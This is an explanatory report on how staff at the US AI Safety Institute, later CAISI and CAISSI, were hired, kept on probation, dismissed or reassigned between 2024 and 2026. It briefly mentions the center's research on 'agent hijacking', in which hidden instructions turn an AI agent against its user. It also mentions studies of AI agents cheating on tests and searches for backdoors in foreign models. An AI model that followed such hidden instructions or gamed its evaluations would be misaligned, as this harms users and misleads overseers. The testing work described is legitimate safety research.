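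Probationers could appeal a dismissal only on narrow grounds. Gilbert Employment Law's *OPM Proposed Rule on Probationer Appeals* (2026) explains that they could go to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) over discrimination based on party affiliation or marital status. Someone dismissed over a problem from before the appointment could also appeal on the grounds that the agency had not followed the right procedure. A probationer who thought the agency had misjudged their work could not appeal to the board.

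NIST's scientific staff had even fewer rights during probation, because the 2012 changes waived the MSPB appeal rule for anyone in the ZP path who was on probation or in a trial period. Unless NIST later reversed this, a model tester dismissed for supporting a political party could not have appealed to the MSPB, while a policy analyst could. Both could still have taken complaints about other kinds of discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and complaints about retaliation for whistleblowing to the Office of Special Counsel.

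### How the April 2025 order changed the default

An employee who reached the end of probation used to keep the job unless the agency acted to remove them. President Trump reversed this on April 24, 2025, in the White House's *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service* (2025). The job now ends on the last day of probation unless the agency certifies in writing, during the final 30 days, that keeping the person "advances the public interest".

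The employee has to show why they should stay. In deciding, the agency head may consider the person's performance and conduct, the agency's needs and goals, and the efficiency of the service. A capable employee can therefore lose the job because the agency no longer wants that kind of work. If someone loses a job only because the agency forgot to do the paperwork, the agency head has 30 days to ask OPM to reinstate them.

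The White House argued that agencies had been keeping poor performers by default. It cited the Government Accountability Office and a 2005 MSPB report, which had recommended that probationers should not become permanent employees automatically. Federal News Network's *OPM tees up more changes for probationary federal employees* (2025) reported that some workforce experts thought probation needed reform, but that the administration's focus on terminations worked against probation's purpose of securing good staff. Automatic dismissal forces managers to make a decision, but a slow or distracted agency loses people it wanted to keep. That risk is greatest in an office where many people finish probation at around the same time.

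The certification rule took effect after 90 days, on July 23, 2025. A policy analyst who joined AISI in September 2024 would have needed a certificate in September 2025, when the institute had already become CAISI. The order may not have shortened the three-year probationary period for NIST's scientists, because it makes an exception where a statute provides otherwise, and NIST's personnel system is based on a statute.

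Trump also cancelled the old appeal rules and let OPM decide whether to replace them. OPM formally repealed them on June 24, 2025. In December, OPM (2025) proposed to hear the appeals itself. It has done so since September 2, 2026, under its *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals*, but only for four groups of employees.

Probationers' appeal rights in the interim are unclear. Gilbert Employment Law says the old appeal route was abolished in June 2025, but Government Executive (2026) still described the MSPB in July 2026 as the place for probationers to appeal. Some probationers may have kept a statutory right to appeal after the regulation ended.

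### Why a new office is almost entirely on probation

In an established office, only the most recent hires are on probation. If an office has 100 permanent employees and replaces eight of them each year, about eight will be on probation at any time with a one-year probation period, and up to 24 with a three-year period. In a new office that recruits from outside, everyone is on probation for at least the first year.

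Raimondo named AISI's first leaders in February 2024, and most of the people known to have joined did so in April 2024 or later. In mid-February 2025, anyone who had entered federal service to work there after mid-February 2024 would still have been in their first year.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes "virtually all" of the institute's staff as probationary. The think tank's post gives no count. The claim is very plausible for AISI's own new hires, but it can't apply to everyone who worked there. Borrowed staff were not on probation at NIST, and Elham Tabassi had been at the agency for years.

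The post also counts some employees who had moved between agencies or become managers for the first time. Conrad Stosz, who moved from OMB in August 2024, may have been in this group, depending on the kinds of job he left and took. New managers face a smaller risk, because a federal employee who fails probation as a new supervisor normally returns to a non-supervisory job at the same grade.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

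AISI's best-known outside recruit was Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. His appointment caused a dispute before Commerce announced it in April 2024.

In March, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. The outlet cited at least two anonymous sources who it said had direct knowledge. They said staff objected to Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives priority to the long-term future. Staff reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics of effective altruism argue more generally that its focus on a future AI catastrophe draws attention away from present problems such as bias and misinformation.

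One source in the VentureBeat report alleged that NIST had rushed Christiano through hiring without anyone knowing until that day. VentureBeat also wrote that the choice was said to have come directly from Raimondo. It had asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had received no replies when it published.

Speaking on the record, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that Biden had assigned to NIST. He also understood why measurement scientists would be uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks, and hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment drove away NIST's best scientists. He wrote on X that the quick hire was something to celebrate, given Biden's tight deadlines.

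Much of VentureBeat's report remains unconfirmed. On April 16 the U.S. Department of Commerce confirmed Christiano's appointment. Raimondo said "we've selected these individuals" of all five new leaders, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, welcomed them. These statements show that Raimondo backed the appointment, but not that she imposed it on NIST. VentureBeat's two sources suggest that some staff were angry, but it named no one who had resigned or threatened to, and the extent of the opposition is unknown.

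The allegation of a rushed process is hard to judge without knowing how NIST hired Christiano. Direct hire is meant to be quick and lets an agency hire without ranking candidates, but the agency must still give public notice of the job. VentureBeat called the post non-political, which suggests that he was not a political appointee, but neither VentureBeat nor Commerce gave the type of appointment. If he was an ordinary new federal employee, he was still in his first year in February 2025, despite being one of the institute's most senior people.

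### Five people on February 19, 2025

Suppose five people started at AISI in September 2024, each under a different arrangement. By February 19, 2025, a day when NIST staff were expecting dismissals, they would have been there about five months. The April order did not yet exist, so the older probation rules applied.

The first is a professor on an IPA detail. The second is a scientist on detail from the Department of Energy, where they finished probation years ago. The third is a guest researcher with outside funding. The fourth is a model tester on a term appointment in the ZP path, and the fifth is a policy analyst in a permanent job.

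| Person | Who could end the work | Notice | Appeal | Job they would still have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professor on an IPA detail | NIST or the university | 30 days and a statement of reasons, "where possible" | None under the IPA rules | University post |
| Energy Department scientist on detail | NIST or the Energy Department | No standard period; depends on what the agencies agreed | None against the end of the detail | Energy Department post, with full job protection |
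| Guest researcher | NIST, and usually the researcher or sponsor | No guaranteed minimum | None under the standard agreement | Whatever an outside employer had promised, possibly nothing |
| Model tester on a term appointment | NIST | Written reasons, but no minimum period | No MSPB appeal under NIST's 2012 waiver; some discrimination and retaliation complaints | None |
| Policy analyst on probation | NIST | Written reasons, but no minimum period | MSPB on narrow grounds; some discrimination and retaliation complaints | None |

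NIST could have ended all five arrangements quickly, but the consequences would have differed greatly. The professor and the Energy Department scientist would have gone back to their old jobs. The guest researcher would have lost a place to work but not necessarily an income. The tester and the analyst, the only two whom AISI had hired, would have been unemployed.

The departure of the tester and the analyst would also save NIST the most money, because it paid their salaries in full. NIST might have been reimbursing only part of the professor's salary, and perhaps none of the other scientist's. An administration that wanted to cut costs quickly would have had more reason to dismiss AISI's own employees than to end its visitors' assignments.

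The permanent job gave the analyst almost no advantage over the tester at this point. By October 2025, an analyst with a certificate would have had full job protection and no end date, while the tester would have been more secure than before, but only until the term ended. An established NIST employee doing the same work would already have had full job protection in February.

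## The dismissals feared and made at NIST in early 2025

On February 19, 2025, NIST was reportedly about to dismiss nearly 500 people, including much of AISI's staff. On March 3 it dismissed 73. Few or none seem to have been AISI technical staff, but there is no public count of dismissals at the institute.

### The January memo

On January 20, the day Trump returned to office, OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell (2025), sent agency heads *Guidance on Probationary Periods, Administrative Leave and Details*. He gave them until January 24 to send OPM a list of their probationary employees and told them to decide promptly whether to keep each one. He added that temporary employees with a fixed end date had no more right to appeal than the others.

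The memo covered almost everyone AISI had hired from outside government, since they were still in their first year, but not its borrowed staff.

Ezell also reminded agencies of two ways to take people off their current work without dismissing them. They could put staff on paid administrative leave, for example while restructuring an office, and a department head could send employees to other offices in the department for up to 120 days. Commerce is not known to have done either at AISI.

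The January memo ordered no dismissals. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), OPM told agencies on February 12 to finish dismissing probationary employees by the end of the next day, then on February 14 moved the deadline to February 17. Agencies could keep their best performers in "mission critical" work, but any broader exemption needed OPM's approval.

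OPM also supplied a template letter that gave poor performance as the reason for dismissal. But the court found that OPM had told agencies to choose whom to dismiss by how critical each job was, without reviewing each person's performance.

An agency could not always protect its staff by declaring them essential. In January the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board told OPM she had decided to keep all 20 of her probationary employees. She wrote again in February to explain that 19 of them were working on two recent air crashes and a bridge collapse. An OPM adviser then agreed to exempt them.

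### Kelly leaves

Few senior people at NIST could have made a similar case for AISI. Its director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year to lead the American National Standards Institute, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025).

AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on February 5, two days short of a year after Raimondo named her, as Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported. Under her, AISI had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She announced her departure on LinkedIn almost a month before NIST's dismissals, so she was not one of the 73.

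### The forecast of February 19

Two days after OPM's final deadline, NIST's probationary employees were still waiting to hear whether they would keep their jobs. Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about 15% of its roughly 3,400 employees. They included:

- 74 postdocs
- 57% of the CHIPS staff who worked on incentives
- 67% of the CHIPS staff who worked on research and development

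CHIPS is the semiconductor program that NIST runs under a 2022 law. One office handles $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, and other staff handle $11 billion in research and development. Like AISI, the program was so new that most of its staff were still on probation.

Axios wrote that the cuts would leave AISI "gutted" but gave no number for the institute. Bloomberg Government's more cautious *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, put the total at "as many as roughly 500" and reported that some employees had received verbal notices. But according to some of its sources, the government had not yet made a final decision on how many people to dismiss, and AISI's staff "could" face cuts.

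The prediction about AISI was probably based on how many of its staff were on probation, which Meyer also pointed out the next day. It was reasonable, but it assumed NIST would carry out the whole plan.

Some readers took the plan as settled. Kevin Frazier wrote in Lawfare that Trump had announced plans to dismiss the 497, although the number came from unnamed sources.

At his confirmation hearing, Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI but also said that he would review the department's AI and semiconductor programs.

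### Signs that technical staff might stay

By February 27, AISI's prospects looked better. Axios reported that dismissals had started elsewhere in Commerce and at the CHIPS program office, but that NIST might spare technical staff. Axios's sources put all AISI employees in that group because they had technical expertise. AISI was still working on national security issues with advanced models, and no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

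These sources may have used "technical" loosely. AISI's policy analysts were in NIST's administrative career path, and an analyst can have technical expertise without holding a technical job. If NIST decided whom to dismiss by job, AISI's analysts and operations staff were more likely to be dismissed than its model testers.

AISI also had some support in Congress. According to the same report, Republican senators including Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran had pushed back against gutting the agency. Young and Rounds were two of the four senators who had asked for AISI's first $10 million.

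A court ruling then delayed the dismissals. In the last week of February, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that OPM could not order dismissals at other agencies. He said from the bench that OPM had no such power "under any statute in the history of the universe". His ruling named six agencies, none of them in the Commerce Department.

NIST had planned to dismiss staff on Friday, February 28, but paused because of the ruling, according to Government Executive's *Some agencies are still firing probationers while others have recalled theirs* (2025). Among other agencies that the ruling did not cover, the Patent and Trademark Office, also part of Commerce, still dismissed 86 people. The National Science Foundation rehired its probationary employees, but not the part-time experts, who made up about half of the roughly 170 people it had dismissed.

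The ruling probably isn't why NIST eventually dismissed so few people, since Axios had reported even before NIST paused its plans that technical staff might be safe. More likely, NIST or Commerce treated technical work as mission critical, perhaps partly because of the senators, but neither is known to have explained the choice publicly.

### Seventy-three people on March 3

On March 3, NIST restarted the process and dismissed 73 probationary employees. Government Executive, Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) and Axios all reported that number, citing unnamed sources. Axios added that 42 of the 73 worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff.

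The 73 were about 15% of the 497 in the forecast, and about 2% of NIST's employees.

| Group | Forecast on February 19 | Outcome on March 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of NIST | 497 people | 73 people |
| CHIPS offices | 57% of incentives staff and 67% of research staff | 42 people across the offices |
| Postdocs | 74 people | No figure; probably few or none if NIST spared technical staff |
| AISI | "Gutted" | No figure |

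Dismissals on one day were only part of the losses, as the CHIPS program shows. SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025) cited a Reuters report that 60 of the 140 employees in the CHIPS financing office had left in about a week. Even if all 42 dismissed CHIPS employees came from that office, another 18 had left separately. Some may have resigned, and others may have lost their jobs in the dismissals that began before March 3.

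Nextgov quoted one dismissed employee as saying that NIST had fired two-thirds of the CHIPS staff that Monday. That doesn't fit the other figures, because if the financing office alone had 140 employees, 42 people were at most 30% of the program's staff. The employee may have been describing one part of the program or including people who had already left.

### How many people AISI lost

It is not known how many of the 73 people dismissed on March 3 worked at AISI. If 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices, the number from AISI was at most 31. It was probably much lower, because those 31 came from all the rest of NIST and reportedly included no technical staff. It was zero if NIST counted everyone at AISI as technical, but if NIST went by job type, the 31 could have included a few AISI analysts or operations staff.

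The limit of 31 assumes that the other 42 worked in the CHIPS offices. Nextgov described them as people hired under provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act, which let NIST recruit experts in critical technology fields. Someone hired that way could have worked outside those offices. But Government Executive reported that most of the dismissed employees worked in the CHIPS for America office, so the limit is probably right.

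The number of resignations is also unknown. Of AISI's first seven leaders, only Kelly is known to have left in these weeks. Others on the staff could have accepted deferred resignation, the 2025 offer under which federal employees agreed to leave and stayed on paid leave until a later date. Probationary employees could ask for it too. According to a Justice Department email cited in the court's September order, 27 of 1,273 probationary attorneys had asked for it.

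Axios pointed out that science and technology employees who lost government jobs could find plenty of demand for their skills in the private sector. So could AISI's technical staff who still had their jobs but had spent two weeks expecting to lose them. Some may have left for that reason, though there is no count.

The number of borrowed staff who left is also unknown. The end of an IPA assignment or a detail is not a dismissal, so a count of dismissed probationary employees would not include it. Adam Russell and Rob Reich could both have left in February or March without affecting any of the published numbers.

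### What the courts changed for Commerce employees

The 73 people dismissed from NIST briefly had a chance of getting their jobs back. On March 6, 19 states and the District of Columbia sued the administration in federal court in Maryland. They argued that the dismissals were really mass layoffs, and that agencies had not given states the notice they needed to help people who lost their jobs.

On March 13 Judge James Bredar ordered 18 agencies to reinstate their dismissed probationary employees. *Attorney General Brown Wins Temporary Block on Mass Firings* (2025), from the Maryland Attorney General's Office, lists the Commerce Department among them. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) names NIST specifically.

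Commerce reinstated dismissed employees on March 17 but put them on administrative leave with full pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025). The administration argued that bringing them back fully would require new badges, equipment and paperwork, and that a higher court might soon undo the reinstatements.

States Newsroom's *Fired fed workers won their jobs back, but many linger* (2025) reported that, according to the department's court filing, Commerce had dismissed 791 of its roughly 9,000 probationary employees by March 3. The department reinstated 27 soon afterwards and put the other 764 on leave after Bredar's order. It planned to return them to full duty within a week. If the 791 included everyone dismissed on March 3, NIST accounted for about 9% of the department's total.

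Reinstated employees still had good reason to look for other work. Agencies were preparing formal layoffs, and Alsup had noted that these were legal. AIP warned that probationary and temporary employees would be the most vulnerable.

On April 1, Bredar narrowed his earlier protection, issuing a preliminary injunction that covered only people who lived or worked in the states that had sued, according to *Attorney General Brown Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Trump Administration* (Maryland Attorney General's Office, 2025). Those states included Maryland and Colorado, where NIST has its two main campuses, and California, where AISI had a presence near San Francisco. But AISI had advertised its model-testing job to people anywhere in the country, and the injunction would not have covered someone working remotely from Texas, for example.

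On April 9 a federal appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case. On September 8 it ruled that the states had no standing to sue and told the lower court to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Maryland v. United States Department of Agriculture*.

Commerce began dismissing people again before that ruling, by April 16 according to The Hill's *Commerce refires probationary employees as court order lifts* (2025). Douglas and Volcovici reported for Reuters on a memo to staff at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), another Commerce agency, in which the department's acting general counsel wrote that Commerce was "reverting" each dismissal to its original date. The memo came from the department rather than NOAA, so NIST's 73 probably lost their jobs again in the same way, but this is unconfirmed.

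The California case lasted longer but helped people at NIST even less. On March 4, the day after NIST's dismissals, OPM revised its January memo to say that agencies had the final decision. Its notice of the change claimed that OPM had never directed agencies to take specific performance-based action against probationary employees. Alsup rejected that claim on September 12 and ruled that OPM had unlawfully directed the dismissals, which by then had affected 25,406 people across the government.

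Alsup did not order agencies to take anyone back. He had ordered reinstatement at six agencies in March, but the Supreme Court had paused that order. Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* reported that he expected the Supreme Court to overrule another such order. He also thought many of the dismissed employees had found new jobs, and reorganizations had left many without a post to return to.

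Instead, agencies had to correct their personnel files and tell former employees in writing that they had not been fired for poor performance. Commerce was among the departments covered, according to a press report on the National Association of Federal Veterinarians' page *Court finds OPM unlawfully directed mass firings*. If NIST had used OPM's template letter, the correction could help someone who later applied for another federal job. The government appealed within a week, according to Mealey's *Government Appeals Partial Summary Judgment In En Masse Worker Firing Case* (2025).

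The reinstatement orders did nothing for AISI staff who had resigned or whose assignments had ended, because they covered only dismissed probationary employees.

### About 420 fewer employees by May

NIST published its own figure in June 2025, when Szakal reported in a set of budget slides that the agency had about 420 fewer employees by May, a drop of roughly 12% from 3,400. The total included both cuts to probationary staff and departures through voluntary programs, including deferred resignation, early retirement and buyouts.

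If all 73 dismissals stood and are included in the total number of departures, about 350 departures, or more than four in five, were voluntary. NIST did not publish how many people left voluntarily and how many it dismissed, and it may have rehired some of the 73 or dismissed other probationary employees.

The total includes voluntary departures, while the 497 in the February forecast were all people NIST was going to dismiss. The two numbers are close, but that doesn't mean most of the forecast dismissals happened. If NIST had dismissed all 497 in addition to the voluntary departures, it could have lost more than 800 employees.

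Szakal did not break the figure down by office, so it is of very little use for working out how many people AISI lost. AISI was so small that the total would not have been much different whether it lost half its staff or nobody.

NIST's loss of 12% of its people does not show that AISI lost the same share. Early retirement is for employees with long careers, and most of AISI's own hires had been in government for about a year or less. They were more exposed to probationary cuts than the average NIST employee, but technical staff seem to have escaped the cuts made on March 3.

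The total also leaves out some kinds of departure from AISI. Guest researchers, professors on IPA details and people on detail from other agencies would not count toward the 420 if they left, because NIST was not their employer. NIST described the total as voluntary separation programs plus probationary cuts, so it may also leave out ordinary resignations and transfers, and perhaps Kelly's departure.

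## From Safety Institute to Center, and the turnover of 2026

In June 2025, three months after the dismissals at NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center had a new mission, but its staff still worked for NIST, and Lutnick announced no change to their appointments. Between April and July 2026, the center had three heads. In November it still had no permanent director, and some of its officials were reportedly answering to the White House.

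### What Lutnick changed

Lutnick gave his reasons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He argued that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The center would be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government, with six tasks:

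- help write guidelines and voluntary standards, mainly on the security of AI systems
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign systems
- look for backdoors and other covert behavior in adversaries' systems
- coordinate testing with other agencies, including the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies
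- represent the United States abroad against regulation of American technology that it considers burdensome

Much of this was familiar, because AISI had already written voluntary guidance and tested models under agreements with their developers. Lutnick narrowed the testing to "demonstrable risks", citing cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The emphasis on foreign rivals and on resisting foreign regulation was a larger change.

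Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, welcomed the focus on security and model testing. Its president, Brad Carson, said lawmakers now had to make sure the center had enough resources and authority.

Lutnick's statement does not mention staff. The center stayed inside NIST, so its employees kept the same employer, and the new name would not by itself have ended an appointment or restarted anyone's probation. Nor would it have ended the assignments of borrowed staff, which depended on agreements with the agency.

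The new mission could still have led indirectly to people losing their jobs. Under the certification rule that took effect in July 2025, NIST could consider its own needs and goals when deciding which probationary employees to keep. An analyst whose work no longer fitted the center's mission would have had a weaker case for staying that September than a cybersecurity tester. It is unclear whether NIST refused to certify anyone at the center.

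### Who stayed

AISI's work is easier to trace through the change to CAISI than its staff are. In slides for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) credited CAISI with experiments on "agent hijacking", in which hidden instructions make an AI agent act against its user. NIST had published the first results in January 2025, when the office was still AISI. CAISI later built an automated system that searches for such attacks and used it to compare American and Chinese models.

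Like AISI, the center also had agreements with leading AI companies. These let it get models before release, share results with the developer in confidence, and try to break a model's safeguards without violating the company's terms of service. Some of AISI's staff may have stayed to continue all this work, but the center could also have kept using AISI's test code and contracts after the people who wrote them had left.

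There is little evidence of how long AISI's first seven leaders stayed. Elizabeth Kelly had already left, and Adam Russell left at an unknown date. Mara Campbell had been both acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, but according to NIST, Andrew Kane was chief of staff by March 2026. Campbell had therefore left at least that role, though she may have stayed at NIST or returned to her old agency. Public documents do not show how long Paul Christiano, Rob Reich, Mark Latonero and Elham Tabassi stayed with the center after June 2025, or how long Conrad Stosz stayed after moving over from the White House budget office.

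In May 2026, Peter Cihon represented the center in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon 2026), a presentation he gave with a colleague from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. NIST's staff pages also listed Jodi Casabianca as a research scientist at the center that year. These sources show that both were there in 2026, but only an earlier AISI document could show that either had stayed through the change from institute to center.

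### Seventeen tasks from the AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, about seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement. It recommended more than 90 federal actions and named NIST in over 25 of them. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists 17 of these actions for the center, grouped under six themes: AI security research, national security evaluations, global AI competition, measurement science, coordination between agencies, and voluntary standards.

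NIST's slides match many of the plan's recommendations with work the agency had done or planned by March 2026. They give a good idea of what the center had to do, though they don't number the seventeen.

| Recommendation | Work by the center or with its help |
| --- | --- |
| Build and update AI evaluations related to national security | Tested models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities; chaired a task force of security, energy and health agencies |
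| Evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | Published reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| Develop the science of measuring AI models | Studied how AI agents cheat on tests; built the automated attack system |
| Help federal agencies run their own evaluations | Released draft guidelines on automated evaluations and took public comments until March 31 |
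| Create standards for high-security AI data centers | NIST planned an industry workshop, a review of gaps in existing standards and a draft baseline |
| Bring AI into plans for responding to incidents | Took part in a workshop in May 2026 and later helped write voluntary practices |

Some of NIST's other assignments appear to have been for the agency as a whole. One was to turn a program for evaluating deepfakes into a guideline for forensic examiners. Another was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework.

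The center's own share of the work would have been a lot for a small office. A biologist who can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon is unlikely to be the right person to design a data center standard or write a statistical guide to benchmarks. The center therefore needed several kinds of specialists, some for only part of the work.

### How the center recruited

On December 19, 2025, NIST invited AI experts to register their interest in working with CAISI. It offered "multiple ways to get involved", including federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. It wanted software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, structural biologists, and people who knew how to measure AI systems in real use. The center had offices in downtown San Francisco and Washington and described itself as "a startup within government".

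This was an invitation to fill in a form rather than a job vacancy, and it set no salary, length of appointment or number of posts. The three examples also came with very different terms, from a federal salary and benefits to a guest researcher's usually unpaid stay. Someone at a nonprofit that collaborated with the center might never become part of NIST.

The list of examples did not include assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but it was not exhaustive. AISI had used such an assignment to bring in Russell, and the center could still have borrowed professors the same way.

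The terms are much clearer in a 2026 NIST vacancy notice for a "Member of Technical Staff" on the center's Frontier Assessment team. The team tests American and foreign AI systems, tracks competition between countries and briefs officials. The hire could work alone or lead a team.

#### Length of appointment

NIST issued the notice under direct-hire authority, citing a severe shortage of candidates, as AISI had done for its own jobs. The appointment "may be extended up to four years without further competition". AISI had used the same sentence for its model testers, and it suggests that this job, like theirs, was a term appointment. If so, the center was still hiring technical staff for fixed periods in its third year. Someone who started in September 2026 could stay until September 2030 without competing for the job again.

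#### The trial period

New hires may also have to serve a one-year trial period under the certification rule in Trump's April 2025 order. This would be the largest difference from the jobs AISI advertised. In 2024, a model tester who did nothing wrong would have passed the trial period by default, but one hired on the 2026 terms would need someone at the agency to sign a certificate. The new job would therefore be less secure in its first year, though its maximum length is the same.

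#### Pay and other conditions

The job was open at bands IV and V of NIST's scientific and engineering career path. Band IV applicants needed a year of experience equivalent to at least grade GS-12 in the ordinary federal pay system, and band V applicants needed a year equivalent to at least GS-14. A degree could not replace that experience. NIST promoted its pay-for-performance system as a way to recruit and keep talented staff.

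The bands give only a rough idea of salary. The ranges for AISI's earlier technical jobs went up to the federal pay ceiling, which was $195,200 in 2025, and anyone NIST hired at band V in 2026 was probably paid close to the ceiling too.

Applicants had to submit a résumé of no more than two pages. NIST also wanted candidates committed to making the government more efficient and "passionate about the ideals of our American republic".

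Recruitment remained difficult. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the people the center needed could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes him as wanting an organization that could attract talented people "for tours of duty". Kratsios treated short service as the way to get specialists who would not make a career in government, rather than as a stopgap until the center could offer permanent jobs.

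#### Work with nonprofits

The center also got help from outside organizations through cooperative research agreements and similar arrangements. By March 2026 its partners included RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon University and METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models. NIST listed the benefits as access to private benchmarks and to data on how AI was spreading through the economy. The center later signed an agreement with another nonprofit, OpenMined.

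NIST also counted more than 290 organizations in its AI consortium, whose employees were likewise not center staff.

### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns became the center's director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. Accounts differ on whether he was fired or resigned. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a director who was "hired and then fired within days", without naming him or giving a reason. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that he was asked to resign. The MeriTalk article also describes him both as "removed" and as one of two directors to resign.

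These versions are compatible if Burns resigned because he had no real choice. The distinction still matters because a resignation would not appear in a count of dismissals, and someone who resigns usually has fewer grounds to contest the outcome.

The reason is less certain. According to the Post, as MeriTalk relays it, Burns lost the job after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI had agreed to test. The Associated Press neither confirms nor contradicts this. If the Post is right, Commerce had appointed a director whose past employer the White House did not know. His past job would not have formally barred him from being hired, since federal conflict-of-interest law mainly concerns current financial interests and particular matters. Neither outlet reported that he had such a conflict.

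Burns's type of appointment is also unclear. He had already left Anthropic, so he was not on loan from the company. Whether he was an ordinary new employee on probation or a political appointee, he would have been equally easy to dismiss.

Chris Fall replaced Burns about a week after the Post's report. Unlike Burns, Fall was already well known to the administration. He had been a senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce and, before that, a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. He also directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration.

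Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a Commerce official said the appointment had been interim from the outset. That would explain the short stay, but the official was speaking after Fall had resigned, and Commerce had given Fall the title of director, not acting director.

An interim post could have been a detail from his job as an adviser, since three months is within the 120-day limit for details inside a department. However, neither Bennet nor MeriTalk mentions a detail.

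Arvind Raman, already director of NIST and an under secretary of commerce, then became the center's acting director while still running the rest of the agency. According to Bennet, he had spent the previous weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post, and Commerce expected to name one "in the coming weeks". On November 8, more than 15 weeks later, the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent head.

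### The name CAISSI

By October 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name's likely legal basis is Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on September 29. The order requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

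The order covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. It does not require agencies to change older regulations, contracts or other historical documents. The order defines "super intelligence" as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the new term did not change the center's subject.

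NIST quickly updated its general page on AI, on September 30. The page is now called *Super intelligence* (2017) and still carries its original publication date. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* quotes NIST as saying it was updating its communications "as directed". Reuters was using the name CAISSI by October 12, so the center probably changed its name in the two weeks after the order.

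The exact date is uncertain, and so is who chose the name. The order specified which term agencies should use, but its main instructions don't mention the center. Replacing only the term would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". Someone at Commerce, NIST or the White House must have rearranged the words and added "Advancing", perhaps to keep an abbreviation close to the old one.

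The center's work hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks that Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". As with the June 2025 renaming, there is no sign that the new name affected anyone's appointment.

### Reporting to the White House

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters did not name the officials and could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment.

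A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around April, the month Burns arrived and left. A White House official told the publication that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI.

The dispute over Burns could have been one of those problems. If the White House learned about his background only after Commerce had appointed him, that would be a clear failure of coordination. The timing suggests a link, but neither official is reported to have made one.

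On November 8 the Associated Press gave a somewhat different account, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report "informally" to a White House office. The article does not name the office or give the number of officials asked, so it may describe the October plan in operation or a looser version of it.

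#### Are these details?

Neither report establishes that the three officials are on formal details, which are temporary assignments in which federal employees keep their permanent positions. "Move" in the October report could equally mean a detail, a permanent transfer or a new reporting line. "Informally" in the November report suggests that the officials are not on details, because agencies normally document these assignments and agree on their terms.

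On the present evidence, the safest description is an informal reporting arrangement that may or may not have become something more. The possibilities would affect the center differently:

- On a detail, NIST would normally keep paying the officials, so the center could lose their work without saving any money.
- After a permanent transfer, they would belong to a White House office, and NIST could use their salaries to hire replacements.
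- Under an informal arrangement, nothing would change on paper. Raman would remain their superior as acting director, while the people directing their work could be in the White House.

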